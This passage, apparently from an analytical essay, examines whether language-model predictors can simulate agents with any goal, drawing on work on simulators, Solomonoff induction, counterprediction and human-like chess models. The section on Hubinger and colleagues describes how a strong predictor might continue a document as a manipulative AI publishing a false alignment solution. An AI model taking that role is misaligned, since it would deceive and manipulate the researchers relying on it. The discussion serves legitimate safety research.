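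A model may still learn to predict some agents better than others. If one kind of author wrote only a millionth of the training text, mispredicting that author by one bit per token would add only a millionth of a bit to the average loss. Training would do little to correct the error, especially in a model with limited capacity. To simulate an agent that never appeared in the data, a model must generalise correctly from those that did. The choice of training text can therefore make some agents much easier to simulate than others, even though log loss itself favours no goal.

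### From predictions to behaviour

In the bus example, sampling works as the derivation requires. If someone starts the text with two reds and lets the predictor continue it at length, the share of reds will settle near 90% in 98.8% of runs and near 10% in the rest. In each run, the predictor ends up imitating one of the two authors, and it keeps the character consistent because it treats the words it has generated as evidence about who is writing.

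The same process can go wrong when an agent relies on information that is missing from the text. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an expert trader who can tell whether a stock is about to rise or fall, and buys or sells accordingly. A model trained on records of the trades and profits, but not the information behind them, correctly learns that the expert buys half the time, sells half the time and always makes a profit.

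When the model has to trade for itself, it buys or sells at random. It then predicts a profit, because every trade in its data was followed by one, but it makes a profit only half the time. A language model can make a similar mistake about who wrote a paper. It may guess Maxwell and then treat the guess as evidence that Maxwell was the author. Douglas and colleagues call these errors auto-suggestive delusions. A larger model trained on more of the same data would make them too, because the original model already predicted the data correctly.

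They also describe a card game in which asking a model to act as a successful agent does not produce the best play. A player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, an opening heart wins half the time whatever follows, and everything else loses. The model learns the game from players who choose at random. Only a quarter of those who open with a diamond play two more, so two-thirds of the winners opened with a heart. When asked to play as a winner would, the model therefore opens with a heart two-thirds of the time. It wins only two-thirds of its games, although it could win them all by always playing diamonds.

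Douglas and colleagues prove that repeatedly retraining the model on its own actions corrects both problems. In the card game, each round of retraining on its own winning games doubles the odds that it opens with a diamond, from 1:2 to 1:1 to 2:1 and so on. They also found that retraining improved small networks on simple games. But retraining makes the model less like a pure predictor of other people's behaviour, because it learns from the results of its own actions.

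The fourth premise therefore needs a qualification. Sampling reproduces an agent's behaviour if the predictor has the information that the agent acts on. In a story, the simulated trader can always make a profit, because the model writes the results as well as the trades. In a real market, the simulated trader would act as confidently as the expert but would not match the expert's success. The card game is less of a problem for the thesis, because the model's data contained no experts, and it accurately simulated random players who happened to win.

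### Whether the thesis is a corollary

janus calls the prediction thesis a corollary of the classical one. A corollary normally follows with little further argument, but this derivation needs three more premises, one of which needs a qualification. The term is loose rather than misleading, because janus did mention the assumption about predictability. It would be more accurate to call the thesis a joint consequence of orthogonality and several claims about prediction.

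The prediction thesis might also hold for many models even if the classical thesis were false. Suppose every mind more intelligent than people inevitably became kind. The classical thesis would fail for superintelligent agents, but a predictor of roughly human ability could still simulate agents as intelligent as itself with any goal, including cruel goals.

For a much more powerful predictor, the answer depends on what "simulate" means. If it only means writing a convincing character, the prediction thesis could be true whatever real agents are like. A novelist can create a brilliant villain without being able to devise brilliant plans. But if it means producing actions as competent as the agent's own, a model that simulated a brilliant paperclip maximiser would itself be a counterexample to the supposition that all such minds are kind. If the model and its sampling loop were connected to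 factories, they would reliably make paperclips from many different starting points, and so would pass Armstrong's informal test for having a goal.

A critic could reply that such a system only acts as if it wanted paperclips. That might save the claim that all intelligent agents are kind, but the system would still endanger anyone in its way. On the demanding meaning of "simulate", the prediction thesis therefore implies a version of the classical thesis about behaviour, up to the power of the best possible predictor. Calling the prediction thesis a "corollary" suggests the reverse, that the classical thesis implies it.

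### What Hubinger and colleagues build on it

In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) write that the thesis "seems basically right", meaning that people can steer predictors towards different targets. They think powerful predictors could be used safely, both for this reason and because prediction is a simple objective, which may make it easier to instil than most others.

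They imagine a language model as predicting what a camera will show. The "camera" is the whole procedure that turns events in the world into training text, including what people post online and how developers collect and filter it. A prompt acts as an observation through this camera. The model infers what kind of world probably produced the observation, then predicts what else the camera would show. In the bus example, the observation was two reds, which probably came from a world in which the red campaigner was writing.

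Users could therefore choose prompts that make a helpful author likely. The paper's main example is having a model predict what human researchers would write about AI safety. When Hubinger and colleagues gave a version of GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it wrote that there was no single solution. When they described the document as a technical report from ARC, an AI safety organisation, it wrote an introduction promising a full solution. They could not tell whether this was the model's best attempt. A prompt can specify that a document *claims* to solve a problem, but it cannot specify that the solution works.

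The main danger is that the most likely author of very good work may not be human. An exceptionally strong chess game almost certainly came from human players in 1990, but from a computer by 2022. The same could happen with research. Suppose that one author in 1,000 is an AI that wants to manipulate its readers, and that half of such AIs would publish an apparently complete solution to the alignment problem, compared with one human author in 10,000. By Bayes' rule, a document presenting such a solution has about an 83% chance of coming from a manipulative AI. A good predictor would then continue the document as that AI would.

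A predictor could be dangerous without being superintelligent. Hubinger and colleagues compare it to a human researcher who is trying as hard as possible to do what a malign superintelligence would do. Nobody should trust this researcher's advice, even though the researcher has only human abilities. They also had one version of GPT-3.5 write an essay about the future of AI, then added the words "This article was written by", which the model completed with "an AI writer". This suggests that the model already assigned substantial probability to an AI author, though its post-training may have made that completion more likely.

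They therefore recommend prompts that lead a model to predict humans working without AI. Otherwise, they argue, the method would be safe mainly in worlds where AI would be safe anyway, because a model that predicts a future full of malign AIs will also predict what those AIs write. If the prediction thesis is true, the flexibility that lets a user prompt a model to simulate a careful researcher also lets the model simulate a manipulative AI.

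### Whether "simulator" is the right word

Yudkowsky's *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) concludes that models like GPT-4 are "not Imitators, nor Simulators, but Predictors". One of his examples is an actress who knows someone well enough to guess their mistakes. She can play the part perfectly, mistakes included, without being equally prone to error. Similarly, someone who predicts how a piece of flint will break does not have to behave like flint.

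Another of his examples uses hash functions, which turn text into a short string of characters and are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Suppose a web page lists several hashes, each followed by the original text. The person who made the list started with the texts and computed the hashes. A model reading from left to right gets the hash first, so it would have to reverse the hash to predict the text. The writer never did that, so a model that made such predictions would not be simulating the writer.

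This is a strong objection to the idea that a language model works by running a small copy of the author inside itself. Some readers took janus's essay to mean that, but its main claim is about the text that the sampling loop produces. On this reading, the text so far is the state of the simulated world, the model supplies the rule for what happens next, and each new token is one step of time. The model can calculate each step by any method. Similarly, a weather forecast can come from equations for the movement of air or from patterns in old weather records, and both can produce a sequence of maps that looks like weather.

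*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of research on how AI models work internally, distinguishes two hypotheses. The simulation hypothesis is that a model trained hard enough to predict text will simulate the processes that caused the text. The prediction orthogonality hypothesis is that such a model may simulate agents with various goals and degrees of optimality. The review cites evidence that language models represent the people, objects and situations in a passage and update these representations as it goes on. This suggests that models track the world a text describes, but not that they reproduce an author's thinking step by step. Prediction orthogonality doesn't require models to reproduce that thinking, because it concerns only what the simulated agents do.

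The word "simulator" is useful even if it implies nothing about a model's inner workings, because it distinguishes a good predictor from other programs that repeatedly update a state, such as a chess engine. A good predictor that takes over a beginner's game will go on playing like a beginner, whereas a chess engine will start playing to win.

Hubinger and colleagues prefer "predictive model" because they consider it more specific about what the model generates. They also doubt that a capable model could simulate only one author at a time, since what people write depends on their surroundings and on other people. The term "predictor" also has problems. Commenters on Yudkowsky's post objected that the training task does not settle what kind of system training produces. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* similarly argues that stressing next-token prediction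 confuses levels of description. At the level where an AI predicts tokens, a human brain predicts the next piece of sensory data, but few people would call that a full description of a human.

"Predictor" is the safer word for the network because it describes what training rewards without implying anything about how the network works. "Simulation" is a fair description of the sampled text, as long as it isn't taken as evidence of how the network produces that text. The prediction orthogonality thesis, which can be stated without either word, is that sampling from a model that predicts well enough can produce the behaviour of an agent with almost any goal.

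## Whether agents can be predicted

The derivation of the prediction orthogonality thesis assumes that it is possible in principle to predict agents. Whether this is true depends on who or what makes the predictions:

- An ideal observer watches from outside the agent's world and has unlimited time and memory.
- A computable predictor is a program that always finishes its calculation, however long that takes.
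- An embedded predictor is part of the agent's world, so its forecasts can affect what the agent does.
- A trained model has learned from a finite collection of examples.

Whether an agent can be predicted also depends on what counts as success. Suppose a man chooses among six lunch dishes by rolling a die. Nobody can reliably name his next dish, but a forecaster who gives each dish a probability of 1/6 has done as well as anyone could. Simulating him requires only these probabilities, because a simulation that samples from them chooses each dish as often as he does.

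A forecaster is calibrated if events happen as often as its probabilities imply. For example, it should rain on 70% of the days for which it gave a 70% chance of rain. Accurate simulation also requires the probabilities to be right given everything that has happened so far. If a guard works every second night, a forecaster that always gives a probability of 1/2 is perfectly calibrated, but sampling from its forecasts would produce a guard who sometimes works three nights in a row. This forecaster has a log loss of 1 bit a night, while one that predicts the pattern has a log loss of zero.

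### An ideal observer

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a general method for predicting sequences of symbols. It uses the same weighted mixture of computable hypotheses as AIXI, and its forecast is the weighted average of their predictions.

Let $\mu$ be the true source of a sequence of 0s and 1s. To predict an agent, the source has to include its surroundings, because what an agent does depends on what happens to it. Let $K(\mu)$ be the length in bits of the shortest program for the source. Solomonoff's method has a limited total error, for the following reasons:

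1. The mixture $M$ includes the true source with a weight of about $2^{-K(\mu)}$. It therefore gives any stretch of behaviour at least that fraction of the probability that the source gives it.
2. Taking logarithms, the mixture's total log loss exceeds the source's own by at most about $K(\mu)$ bits, even if the sequence never ends.
3. If the true probability of a 1 is $p$ and the forecast is $q$, the expected extra log loss is at least $2(p-q)^2/\ln 2$ bits.
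4. So the expected squared errors, added up over the whole sequence, cannot exceed a fixed total.

If $M_t$ and $\mu_t$ are the probabilities that the mixture and the source give to a 1 at step $t$, the bound is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} E\left[(M_t-\mu_t)^2\right] \le \frac{\ln 2}{2}\,K(\mu)$$

For a source with a 1,000-bit program, the total is at most about 347. A forecast that is wrong by 0.1 adds 0.01 to the total, so the expected number of forecasts wrong by 0.1 or more in an endless sequence is below 35,000. *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Löf Random Sequences* (Hutter and Muchnik, 2007) proves a similar bound for a different measure of error, and shows that the number of large errors is very unlikely to exceed it by much. The paper also constructs a sequence that passes every computable test for randomness but on which one version of the method never converges. Such sequences have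 a combined probability of zero.

The only property of the agent that affects the bound is the length of its program, so the same bound applies to a paperclip maximiser and a charity worker whose programs are equally long. A brilliant agent can have a lower bound than a muddled one. A program that plays perfect chess by searching every line of play is short, whereas a program that reproduces one club player's bad habits might be very long. An ideal observer has time to run the perfect player's search, but no real predictor does, so foreseeing a smarter agent's moves is a separate problem.

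The bound assumes that the source is computable, though the source may include random choices. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) points out that treating the bound as a universal guarantee means assuming that nature produces only computable patterns, which is hard to assess. Some theoretical agents, such as AIXI, are incomputable and so break the assumption. $K(\mu)$ also depends on the choice of reference computer, as AIXI's performance does, and a strange enough choice can make $K(\mu)$ arbitrarily large.

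### Computable predictors

No program can carry out Solomonoff's method exactly or match its generality. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, the AI researcher Shane Legg (2006) proves that for every computable predictor there is a computable sequence that it gets wrong at every step. Each term of this sequence is the opposite of what the predictor predicts from the earlier terms.

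Suppose a predictor always predicts whichever symbol has been more common so far, or 0 if there is a tie. A sequence defeats it if each symbol is the opposite of the prediction. The predictor starts with 0, so the first symbol is 1. It then predicts 1, so the next symbol is 0. The count is now tied, so it predicts 0 and the next symbol is 1. The sequence continues to alternate between 1 and 0, which is an easy pattern to spot.

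The problem remains if the predictor gives probabilities. The recipe can always write the symbol to which the predictor gave the lower probability. That probability is at most 1/2, so after a million symbols the predictor has lost at least a million bits, whereas another predictor that contained the recipe could have lost none.

As with the orthogonality thesis, the order of the quantifiers matters. No single computable predictor learns every computable sequence, although each such sequence has a predictor that learns it, because a program can generate the sequence and read off the next symbol.

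Legg also shows that a predictor able to learn every sequence with a program of up to $n$ bits must itself take roughly $n$ bits or more. This is because the predictor's own program, with a few extra instructions, can generate a sequence that the predictor fails to learn. A predictor with a short program therefore fails on some sequence that also has a short program. A simple predictor can still learn *some* very complex sequences. If an agent works through a million random errands and then rests forever, a program that always predicts "rest" will be right once the errands end.

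There is also good news for the prediction thesis in Legg's paper. For every $n$, there is a single computable predictor that eventually learns every sequence with a program of up to $n$ bits, and it needs only slightly more than $n$ bits itself. For $n = 1{,}000$, it needs about 1,021 bits plus a fixed overhead. It works as follows:

1. The predictor contains the number $h$ of programs of up to $n$ bits that go on producing symbols forever.
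2. It runs all programs of up to $n$ bits side by side until $h$ of them have produced enough symbols to cover the past and one step more.
3. It looks for a program whose output matches the past, and predicts whatever that program produced next.

Programs that stop producing symbols eventually drop out, and those that produce the wrong symbols stop matching. This has the same form as janus's claim that one model can simulate any agent, within the limit of its power. If the agents are deterministic and "power" means the maximum program length the predictor can handle, the claim is a theorem.

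The theorem covers only deterministic sequences, and "eventually" could mean after an extremely long time. The predictor also requires $h$, which no program can compute for every $n$. A program that could do so would be able to learn every computable sequence by using ever larger values of $n$, which Legg has shown to be impossible.

Legg's limit is high for real models. If each of GPT-3's 175 billion parameters takes 16 bits, they total 2.8 trillion bits, so the limit allows GPT-3 to predict some very complicated agents. It does not imply that GPT-3 can predict most of them.

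### Agents that defy the forecast

Legg's recipe defeats a predictor by running it, but in everyday life an agent may only need to hear a forecast to defeat it. The philosopher Michael Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, gives the example of an insurance agent who turns down a driver with a very bad record. The driver realises that the insurance agent expects another accident, and may drive more carefully as a result.

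Scriven focuses on people who would rather prove a predictor wrong than choose the option they would otherwise prefer. Keeping the forecast secret doesn't prevent this if the person knows everything the predictor knows and has time to work out what follows from it, because the person can then reproduce the forecast and do something else. Scriven concludes that the predictor's information must lead either to a false prediction or to none.

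Lewis and Richardson (1966), in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, find that Scriven's argument tacitly assumes that the predictor and the person avoiding prediction can both have enough time to calculate when they face each other. The failure to predict is significant only if the predictor has time to finish calculating, and it happens only if the other person has time to repeat the calculation.

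Suppose a predictor and an avoider can each finish only by taking more steps than the other. They cannot both finish, because two numbers cannot each be larger than the other. A predictor with 1,001 steps can predict an avoider with 1,000, and an avoider with 1,002 can outwit that predictor. The fact that some avoider can outwit any given predictor doesn't imply that a single avoider can outwit every predictor, and neither does the fact that some predictor can predict any given avoider.

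Scriven could instead imagine an avoider with no limit, who always waits until the predictor has finished. Lewis and Richardson answer that if the predictor were unlimited too, neither would ever stop, and they do not accept that endless calculation is possible even in principle. Having the predictor reverse its first answer would not help Scriven's critics either, because the avoider will reproduce the predictor's final answer and do the opposite.

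Speed no longer matters if the predictor has to announce its forecast to the agent. In *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, the philosopher Jenann Ismael (2019) describes a box with a red light and a green one. If it is told that it will flash green, it flashes red, and vice versa. Anyone who can write a simple program could build such a box. No amount of knowledge or computing power would let a predictor announce the right colour to it.

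A bystander who hears the announcement can predict the box's response perfectly, and so can a predictor that keeps its real forecast to itself. The announcement fails because it is one of the causes of the response it describes. Ismael points out that the same connection can also make a prediction come true. If someone asks a machine what answer it is about to display, whatever it displays will be correct.

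A predictor inside a deterministic world may have to settle for probabilities, even when the agent has no wish to defy it. In such a world the present state and the laws of nature fix the future, but Ismael argues that only the *total* state does this, and that no predictor inside the world can establish that it has accounted for everything. For example, a flash of light that is now half a light-hour away will arrive in thirty minutes, and no signal can bring news of it sooner.

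### Forecasts that allow for their own effects

Scriven argues that people can defy probabilities as well as definite predictions. If a predictor concludes that someone will choose from a certain group of options $r$% of the time, that person can choose from the group $(100-r)$% of the time instead. This works for most values of $r$, but if $r$ is 50, the person will choose from the group 50% of the time, as predicted.

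To see when such an escape exists, let $q$ be the announced probability that an agent will act, and let $f(q)$ be the probability that it does act after hearing the announcement. The forecast is correct if

$$f(q) = q$$

For Scriven's rule, $f(q) = 1 - q$, and the solution is $q = 1/2$. Another agent might act exactly when the announced probability is below 1/2.

| Announced probability | What the agent does | How often it acts after this announcement | Predictor's log loss (bits) |
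|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Acts | Always | 2.32 |
| 0.49 | Acts | Always | 1.03 |
| 0.5 | Does nothing | Never | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | Does nothing | Never | 3.32 |

No announced probability is correct, because the agent acts if the number is below 1/2 and does not act otherwise. Changing the forecast each time does not help, since the agent always acts after hearing 0.2 and never acts after hearing 0.9. The predictor therefore cannot be calibrated, even though the agent's rule is simple and deterministic. The best it can do is announce 1/2 and lose 1 bit each time.

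A predictor could hide this failure by alternating between 0.499 and 0.5. The agent would then act half the time, so the forecasts would look calibrated to anyone who rounded them to the nearest per cent, but not to someone who saw the exact figures.

The problem arises because the agent's behaviour jumps at 1/2. If $f$ has no jumps, there is always at least one correct forecast, because a curve that starts at or above the line $y = q$ and ends at or below it must meet it somewhere. Suppose that Scriven's driver has a 30% chance of an accident if the insurer announces 0%, and that this chance falls steadily to 10% as the announced figure rises to 100%. Then $f(q) = 0.3 - 0.2q$, and the insurer can correctly announce 25%. People usually respond to forecasts more like the driver than like the box with two lights, although a determined enough person can behave like the box.

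Randomising what the agent hears can also restore a consistent forecast. *Reflective Oracles* (2015) begins with programs that try to predict one another. If programs A and B each need the other's output, they can't get it by simulation, because neither simulation would finish. The paper instead lets the programs consult an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program can settle.

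Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, define the oracle precisely. A program can ask it whether some program, possibly the one asking, has a probability greater than $p$ of producing the output 1. For programs that always produce a 0 or a 1, the oracle has to follow three rules:

- If the probability is greater than $p$, it answers yes.
- If the probability is less than $p$, it answers no.
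- If the probability is exactly $p$, it may answer at random, with any chance of saying yes.

Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether it is more than 50% likely to output 1, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. Let $a$ be the chance that the oracle answers yes, so that the program outputs 1 with probability $1-a$. If $a$ is below 1/2, this probability is above 1/2, so the oracle should always answer yes, which would make $a$ equal to 1. If $a$ is above 1/2, the oracle should always answer no, which would make $a$ equal to 0. Only $a = 1/2$ is consistent, because the program then outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and in that case the rules allow the oracle to answer at random.

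Like the agent in the table, this program does the opposite of the prediction it receives, but it receives only a yes or a no, not the number $a$. If it could base its decision on the exact value of $a$, it could make the oracle wrong again.

Leike and colleagues use these oracles to study several agents that try to learn how the others behave. An agent is guaranteed to learn this if its starting beliefs give some probability to what the others really do, which game theorists call a grain of truth. Two predictors with a reflective oracle can each include the other among the opponents they consider. This is usually impossible, because a predictor that considers many possible opponents has to be more powerful than all of them. Leike and colleagues construct a set of strategies that contains every computable strategy and the best responses of agents that are unsure which strategies in the set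 the others are using. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) uses the same methods to construct an agent with consistent beliefs about its own future behaviour.

No program can be a reflective oracle. At best, a program can produce a series of approximations that converge on the right answers, without indicating how close they are. Reflective oracles therefore show that consistent forecasts exist for agents that respond to those forecasts, but not that anyone could calculate the forecasts in time to use them.

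Language models mostly avoid the problem of agents reacting to predictions about them. The people who wrote the training text finished before the model made its forecasts, so they could not react to them. A character who defies predictions is also easy to simulate, because the prediction is part of the story. If a fortune-teller has just told a stubborn hero that he will choose the red door over the green one, a good model will assign a high probability to him choosing the green door.

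The difficulty returns if something can read the model's probabilities. A user could write a short program that looks up the probabilities the model assigns to "red" and "green" and always adds the less likely word. If those were the only two options, the model would lose at least 1 bit per word, however capable it was.

### What a finite record leaves open

Solomonoff's bound limits the total error, but a trained model has only limited text from which to learn about any one agent. Suppose it would take a program of 100 million bits to reproduce how a certain novelist writes, and she has published a million words. The mixture could then lose up to 100 extra bits per word. That bound is useless, since picking words at random from a list of 100,000 would lose only about 17 bits per word. If the predictor already knows how people write in general, and describing what is special about this novelist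 would take only another 100,000 bits, the bound falls to 0.1 extra bits per word.

The bound also does not specify when the errors will happen. A predictor could be right about an agent for years and then make its mistakes when the agent enters a new situation. Inferring the agent's goals first might improve the predictions, but behaviour alone is not enough to identify those goals.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat a person as a combination of a reward function $R$, which represents what the person wants, and a planner $p$, which turns wants into behaviour. The planner includes all the person's biases and mistakes. An explanation fits the person's policy $\pi$, meaning what they would do in each situation, if

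$$p(R) = \pi$$

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any reward function, some planner makes it fit the observed policy. For example, a woman who loses every game at her chess club may want to win but play badly, may want to lose and be very good at losing, or may not care about the result and choose her moves by habit.

One might hope to rule out the odd explanations by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program and show that this does not work:

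1. Applying the planner to the reward function produces the policy, so no explanation can be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. Given the policy, it takes only a few more bits to write an empty explanation, such as a planner that ignores all rewards and simply follows that policy.
3. So empty explanations are among the simplest that fit.

Reversing both the reward function and the planner also takes only a few bits, so "she wants to lose and is good at it" is about as simple as "she wants to win and is bad at it". Armstrong and Mindermann argue less formally that a realistic explanation would be more complex than an empty one, because it has to specify which of a person's actions are mistakes. In one experiment they cite, irrelevant numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of what people want would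 have to separate out every bias of this kind.

This is a serious problem for anyone who wants an AI to learn human values by watching people. It is less of a problem for prediction, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows the whole policy and can predict every action. Their result therefore implies that someone could predict a person completely without knowing what the person wants.

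A trained model does not capture the whole policy, however. Suppose the chess club gives the woman a computer that suggests the best move. If she wants to win, she will start following its advice. If she wants to lose, she can use it to see which moves to avoid. If she plays by habit, she will ignore it. All three explanations fit her past games equally well, so a predictor could have a perfect record and still be unable to tell what she will do with the computer. The same problem arose with the agent in the platform game, whose behaviour in training did not show whether it would go to the coin or to the end of the level.

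Simplicity can help predict new behaviour even though it does not identify goals. For example, "she will play as before until game 1,000 and then do the opposite" needs about 10 more bits than "she will play as before", to specify the number 1,000, so it starts with about a thousandth of the shorter hypothesis's weight in Solomonoff's mixture. But simplicity can't be used to choose between explanations of similar length, and a trained network may not favour the same explanations as an ideal observer. According to Sterkenburg, a basic lesson of machine learning is that every learning method relies on assumptions that help it in some circumstances and make it fail in others.

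A language model also has more evidence to work from than chess moves. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people who agree about one another's motives must share assumptions about which motives are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Novels, letters and court reports are full of people explaining what others did and why, so a model trained on them can learn to apply similar assumptions. This should help it predict human characters in new situations. These assumptions are less helpful for predicting an agent whose motives and mistakes are unlike any that people have described.

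### What the prediction thesis requires

In janus's derivation, "in principle" requires only that each agent's behaviour has probabilities that an ideal observer could learn. Solomonoff's bound guarantees this for computable agents, whatever their goals and however well they pursue them. Someone who rejects the assumption would have to argue that people or machines do something that no program, even one with access to random numbers, could reproduce.

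The thesis is about a single trained model, so it also requires computable predictors that cover a wide range of agents, and training that produces something close to one of them. Legg proves that such predictors exist for deterministic agents. No theorem shows that training on a finite collection of text will produce one. Experiments are needed to find out whether it does, and it may for some agents but not for others.

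Ambiguity about goals is less of a problem for the thesis than it first appears. A prompt can simply state that a chess player wants to lose. The model then has to predict how such a player would use the computer's advice, but it doesn't have to infer the motives of the woman at the club. If the prompt leaves the motive open, a good predictor will spread its probability over the possibilities, and a sampled story will usually settle on one of them, producing a believable player who may not match the real one. The ambiguity matters much more for forecasting what a particular person or machine will do in an unfamiliar situation.

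Agents that read the model's own probabilities are a real exception. The model's limited power is a weak reason to exclude them, because a program that picks the less likely word takes only a few lines of code, though it relies on the model's calculations. The program is unpredictable because it has access to the forecast, and an agent with the same goals and intelligence but no such access could be easy to predict. The exception resembles the goals that Armstrong excluded from the classical thesis because they refer to the agent's own intelligence. It is a reason to read janus's "any objectives" as "more or less any", Bostrom's original wording.

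## Whether a better predictor must predict more capable agents

According to janus, a model's power limits how competent its simulated agents can be, but not how incompetent. One reason to doubt the second half of this claim is that the characters language models write have generally become more knowledgeable and better at reasoning as the models have improved. If better prediction made every character more capable, a powerful enough predictor could no longer simulate a beginner, and the thesis would hold only for agents above a minimum level of competence that rose as the model improved.

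janus denies that there is such a floor, because "being smarter does not make you unable to predict stupid systems". Nor does it make anyone worse at predicting the weather, which has no goals. Training does not favour skilled characters either. The people in the training text rarely do what would serve their goals best, and some tokens, such as the year in a date stamp, are not part of anyone's plan. janus concludes that neither the model nor its characters need become better agents as the loss falls.

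### What a lower loss rewards

A predictor's expected log loss is the uncertainty in the source, called its entropy, plus the extra loss from any difference between the forecast and the true probabilities. The predictor can reduce only the extra loss, so it improves by matching the source's probabilities more closely, whether the source acts wisely or foolishly.

Suppose a beginner at chess reaches a position where she will find the best move with probability 0.1, blunder with probability 0.6 and play something else with probability 0.3. A forecaster who expects sound play gives 0.8 to the best move and 0.1 to each alternative. The expected loss is

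$$-0.1\ln 0.8 - 0.6\ln 0.1 - 0.3\ln 0.1 \approx 2.09$$

in nats, the unit for natural logarithms (one nat is about 1.44 bits). The true probabilities cost only 0.90 nats. To close the gap, the forecaster has to expect worse chess. Someone who sampled moves from the improved forecast would find the best one a tenth of the time instead of four-fifths.

Now suppose that half the players are masters, who find the best move with probability 0.9, blunder with probability 0.02 and play something else with probability 0.08. A predictor that cannot tell who is playing does best by giving every player the average probabilities of 0.5 for the best move, 0.31 for a blunder and 0.19 for something else. A better predictor might recognise the masters from their earlier moves.

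| Player | Loss if the predictor cannot tell | Loss if it can | Chance that a sampled move is the best one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 1.27 | 0.90 | Falls from 0.5 to 0.1 |
| Master | 0.78 | 0.38 | Rises from 0.5 to 0.9 |
| Average | 1.03 | 0.64 | Stays at 0.5 |

As the predictor improves, the two players it simulates differ more in skill, but their average standard of play stays the same. The same happens whenever a predictor whose forecasts were already right on average learns to distinguish between agents.

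The characters that language models simulate have become more competent as the models improved because early models wrote less competently than nearly anyone in their training data. Predicting those writers more accurately therefore meant writing more competently. A poor model might garble one word in five when continuing the letters of a man who misspells one in fifty. Training will reduce the model's errors to one in fifty, but it does not reward spelling better than he does.

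### Chess players of chosen strengths

Chess is a good place to test this because websites record millions of games and the players' ratings. A player rated 200 points above an opponent wins roughly three-quarters of the time. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) took games from the site Lichess, where the average rating is about 1500, and sorted them into nine rating bands from 1100 to 1900. Each band supplied about 500,000 test positions. They scored each program by how often it chose the move the person had played.

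The researchers began with Stockfish, a leading chess engine, and weakened it by limiting how many moves ahead it could look. Depending on the limit, it chose the same move as the human player 33% to 41% of the time. Every version matched strong players better than weak ones, and the strongest versions were the best predictors of players at almost every level. Weakening the engine made it lose more often without making it play more like a weak human. Leela, an engine that learns by playing against itself, matched at most 46% of human moves, and each version predicted players in all rating bands about equally well.

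The researchers then trained nine networks called Maia, adapted from Leela's design, to predict the next human move. Each learned from 12 million human games in one rating band. Leela can go from random moves to superhuman strength in that many games of self-play, but Maia learned to make human moves. Each Maia was most accurate for players rated at or just above its training band, with peak accuracy of 51% to 53%. Within the nine bands, every Maia predicted human moves more accurately than every version of Stockfish and Leela. Letting Maia search through future moves, as strong engines do, lowered its accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points.

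Maia can also predict errors. When a player makes a terrible mistake, such as giving away a queen, Maia predicts the exact move more than a quarter of the time. CSSLab (2020), the Toronto research group's site, explains that nobody could predict such blunders if weak players simply played good moves mixed with random mistakes. Much of the weakness in their play therefore follows patterns that a model can learn.

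One result seems to count against janus. Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues report in *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* that each Maia plays above the level it trained on. They explain that Maia plays like a committee whose members' individual mistakes average out. Suppose a player finds the best move 30% of the time and plays each of seven bad moves 10% of the time. A program that forecasts this player perfectly and always plays the most likely move will find the best move every time. The extra strength comes from choosing the most likely move instead of sampling from the forecast.

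A later model, *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024), covers all skill levels with a single network that is given both players' ratings. Its perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely moves that would leave a predictor just as uncertain, was 4.07, compared with a previous best of 4.67. Its predictions also varied more consistently with rating. The original Maias might predict that players find the correct move at one level, miss it at the next and find it again at the one after. In a random sample of positions, the predicted probability of the correct move rose steadily with rating 1% of the time for the original Maias and 27% of the time for Maia-2. Better prediction here went with clearer differences between weak and strong players, as in the example of the beginner and the master.

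*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) used one network design for two purposes, and the training target determined whether the result played like a person or like an engine. The version trained on human games, Maia-3, matches 57.1% of human moves on a standard test, and *Matilda* (2026), a later chess paper, calls it the most accurate current predictor of human moves. Training the same design on the chess engine Leela's games against itself raised Leela's rating by more than 100 points and helped it beat Stockfish in several tournaments.

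These scores mostly concern single moves. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) tested whole games in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*. Their model, Allie, learned from 91 million human games labelled with the players' ratings. In a study with 2,412 people on Lichess, the researchers set Allie to play at each opponent's level. The table gives the rating its results implied.

| Version of Allie | Against players rated 1100 | Against players rated 2500 |
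|---|---|---|
| Moves sampled from the predictions | 1134 | 2136 |
| With search, longer where a person would think longer | 1196 | 2528 |

Without search, Allie was only 34 points off the weak players' level but 364 points short of the experts'. This is close to what janus's formula predicts, since the model's power limited its simulation of experts but not of weak players. Search also improved Allie's predictions of individual moves, but only for players rated about 2300 or higher, who presumably calculate more. Against the weakest opponents, search made the simulation slightly too strong.

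### People who know too much

Language models have a harder task, because most text does not come with a rating of its author's skill. Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2022), in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, had several GPT models simulate 1,500 people, who differed only in their surnames and titles, answering ten general-knowledge questions. According to the prompt, each person could not look anything up and should guess if unsure. The table compares some of the answers with those of real people in an earlier study, giving the median answer and, in brackets, the width of the range containing the middle half of the answers.

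| Question | Correct answer | Real people | davinci (base model) | text-davinci-003 (post-trained) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bones in an adult human | 206 | 190 (108) | 136 (346) | 206 (0) |
| Melting point of aluminium in °C | 660 | 240 (532) | 435 (887) | 660 (0) |
| Earth days in a Martian year | 687 | 365 (376) | 327 (658) | 687 (0) |

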